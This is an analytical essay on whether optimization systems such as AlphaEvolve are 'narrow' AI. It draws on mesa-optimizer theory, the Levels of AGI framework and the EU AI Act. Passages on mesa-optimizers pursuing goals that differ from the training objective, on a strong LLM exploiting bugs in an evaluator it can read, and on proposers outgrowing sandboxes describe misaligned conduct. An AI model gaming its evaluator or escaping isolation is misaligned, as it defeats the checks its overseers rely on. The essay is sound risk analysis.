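*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a discussion of Bostrom's book on the forum LessWrong, interprets him as holding that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. One commenter replies that an agent in the sense that matters needs some notion of itself. Another says that tools are safer because they are more transparent, and that no agent is going to emerge inside an ordinary constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of rules.

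Both sides can cite the constraint solver. It does search, and if "goal" just means what the search selects for, it has one. It is harmless because it can only assign values to variables. The radio circuit had no notion of itself either, but it was in physical contact with its surroundings, so it could use things outside the experiment. The evidence on unintended solutions therefore bears more on what a system can interact with than on whether it should be called an agent.

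### Can a search produce another searcher?

Bostrom is concerned with the search that people set up. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) look at what the search finds. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it did.

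A search for a good program may find one that is itself an optimizer, because searching is useful for the task. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimizer and the program it finds a *mesa-optimizer*. The mesa-optimizer's internal objective need not match the outer score. In their example, a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and observers can't tell which until they test it in a maze with blue doors and red objects. They warn that such a system could remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal.

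AlphaEvolve's search mode is weak evidence that optimizers arise without being requested, because the user asks for a search heuristic, and every candidate is one, with an objective written into its code. Georgiev and colleagues describe the mode as a "new form of recursion" in which the optimization process itself becomes the object of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues set such cases aside as meta-optimization, meaning that the task itself is to optimize.

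The search for faster matrix multiplication shows how inner and outer objectives can diverge. The evaluator counted multiplications, while the evolved program followed the gradient of a loss function that the LLM had been rewriting during the run. So the inner objective came partly from the search and differed from the user's score. Nothing went wrong, because the program only output a list of coefficients, which an exact check could accept or reject.

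The agent-design loops provide better evidence. No one instructed the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that search, but its winning agents made several attempts at a task and had an LLM choose the best. Meta Agent Search found a similar design for ARC puzzles. Both kinds of agent generate options and select among them by a standard inside the program, which comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

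This supports only limited conclusions, because the inner search covers a handful of attempts at one task and ends when the task does. The technique also probably appeared in the LLM's training data, so the result may be better evidence that LLMs reuse familiar designs than that selection pressure favours inner search. Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2019 that the machine-learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They were most worried about mesa-optimizers whose objectives and methods extend to the real world, whereas the inner searches found so far run briefly and on small tasks.

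On narrowness, their argument mostly concerns the last column of the table. A coding agent evolved with a single benchmark score can attempt any coding task, but its developer has to evaluate it again before using it elsewhere.

### Two formal yardsticks

Two definitions with some standing might settle whether these systems count as narrow. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose Levels of AGI, a framework that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it performs. It rates performance on five levels above "No AI" by comparing the system with people who have the relevant skill.

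| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold is rated Superhuman Narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were rated Emerging AGI because they could attempt nearly any task but did most of them poorly. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so excellent results on a few don't raise its rating.

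AlphaEvolve fits the narrow column better because it cannot take on a task without an evaluator, while Morris and colleagues expect a general system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. On the open mathematical problems in the 2025 white paper, it usually matched the best known construction and sometimes beat it. Very few skilled people can match the record on a well-studied problem, which suggests a rating of Exceptional Narrow for this kind of task, with Superhuman results on a minority of problems.

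That percentile rating measures a person and a system together, since Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. For two-dimensional Nikodym sets, the run without hints was disappointing. They then told the system only that a set leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the known size.

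Two columns are also too few for a system like this. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the framework for treating generality as binary. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a "Broad" column for diverse and complex tasks across several domains, and AlphaEvolve fits there better than in either original column. A finer scale still requires deciding which tasks count and how many a system must pass, which Morris and colleagues leave open. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, reports that existing tests don't yet cover the full breadth of human cognition.

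The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a different purpose and distinguishes general-purpose AI models from general-purpose AI systems, without using human percentiles to define either. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of downstream system. A general-purpose AI system is built on such a model and has the "capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or put it inside other AI systems.

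Gemini is plainly a general-purpose model under this definition. AlphaEvolve is a system that contains one, so the remaining test is whether it can serve a variety of purposes. Google's customer list suggests that it can, because routing warehouse staff and forecasting sales are different purposes to the people who do them. A lawyer could answer that improving code against a score is a single purpose with many applications, and the Act doesn't specify how finely to divide purposes, but the first reading seems better.

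| What someone classifies | Levels of AGI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | General, Emerging in the 2023 table | General-purpose model |
| AlphaEvolve as Google sells it | Narrow, probably Exceptional on suitable problems | Probably a general-purpose system |
| A tool built on AlphaEvolve that only tunes one firm's warehouse routes | Narrow | Probably not a general-purpose system |
| Tool-using coding agent | General, at the level its LLM reaches | General-purpose system |
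| Auto-WEKA, or the toy engine | Narrow | Neither, since it contains no general-purpose model |

The two yardsticks classify AlphaEvolve differently, and it is the system whose classification matters most. The Act also doesn't account for breadth in systems that aren't based on a general-purpose model. The toy engine at the bottom of the table could pack circles, plan routes and set prices in a live shop, and it still wouldn't legally be a general-purpose system.

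Both sources also treat the circumstances of use separately, and neither presents its label for the technology as enough to tell how dangerous a particular use is. Morris and colleagues write that the interface, task, scenario and user substantially affect risk. In the Act, the duties for high-risk systems depend largely on the intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use.

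### Narrowness belongs to a deployment

The best-supported answer is that "narrow" describes a particular deployment, chiefly its objective and its reach, and can't be determined from the engine alone. Coolblue's AlphaEvolve run had a narrow task: it scored each forecasting program by its error over 28 days, with a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand. Suppose another retailer let every candidate program place real orders with suppliers for a week and used that week's profit as the score. AlphaEvolve's code would be unchanged, and it would still receive a program and a number, but the second retailer would be running an open-ended search on its own business.

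The opposite test holds the deployment fixed and changes the engine. Suppose each engine has to pack 26 circles while running on an isolated machine, with a time limit and an exact check of the result. The toy engine, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and a coding agent would find packings of very different quality, but all of them would return 78 numbers, which someone could use or ignore.

Objective and reach deserve more weight than the other features. Knowledge can do harm only through something the system can affect, even if that is just a person who reads its output. The product matters mostly once somebody uses it, and that use is a new deployment with its own objective and reach. For example, Google's use of the Lion optimizer in its model of ad clicks needs an assessment that the original search could not have provided. The exception is a product that goes back into the engine that made it,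 as with the faster training routine for Gemini. The boundary between the two deployments then disappears, and the sequence of runs has to be judged as a whole.

On this view, anyone who claims that an AI service is narrow should specify the evaluator, what the candidates can read and change, the budget, and where the result goes. Saying that the service only optimizes code leaves out these details.

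The most serious objection to calling these systems narrow starts from the principle in Levels of AGI that a definition should focus on a system's potential, not its deployment. Morris and colleagues reason that legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use without making it less capable. By this principle, a broad engine in a narrow job is still a general system. Its owner can change the job by editing one file, and a regulator who waits for that edit may act too late.

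The objection also undermines the second test above, which assumed that a deployment's reach stays the same when the engine changes. Reach includes everything the candidates can actually affect, and a more capable proposer may find routes that the user never listed. Vesper's coding agent, for example, had access to the evaluator's code. Random mutation could do little with that access, but a strong LLM might find bugs in the code. Two runs with otherwise identical settings can therefore differ in reach because they use different engines.

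A deployment counts as narrow only if the proposer inside it cannot get past its boundaries, and judging that takes knowledge of the engine. A sandbox that was adequate may no longer be adequate after the LLM is upgraded, even if the objective is unchanged. Regulators also have good reason to track the engine's potential, since it determines how much damage a careless change of objective or reach could do.

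Even with that concession, the engine's breadth doesn't measure narrowness. The toy engine is a very weak system, but deploying it with control of a live shop is dangerous. The strongest available LLM is very general, but its deployment is narrow if it runs on a machine with no network and can output only 78 numbers, for as long as the isolation holds. The remaining dispute is over how long isolation built by people will hold as proposers improve. Circle-packing results cannot settle this, and Bostrom and Drexler would probably disagree about it more than about any definition.
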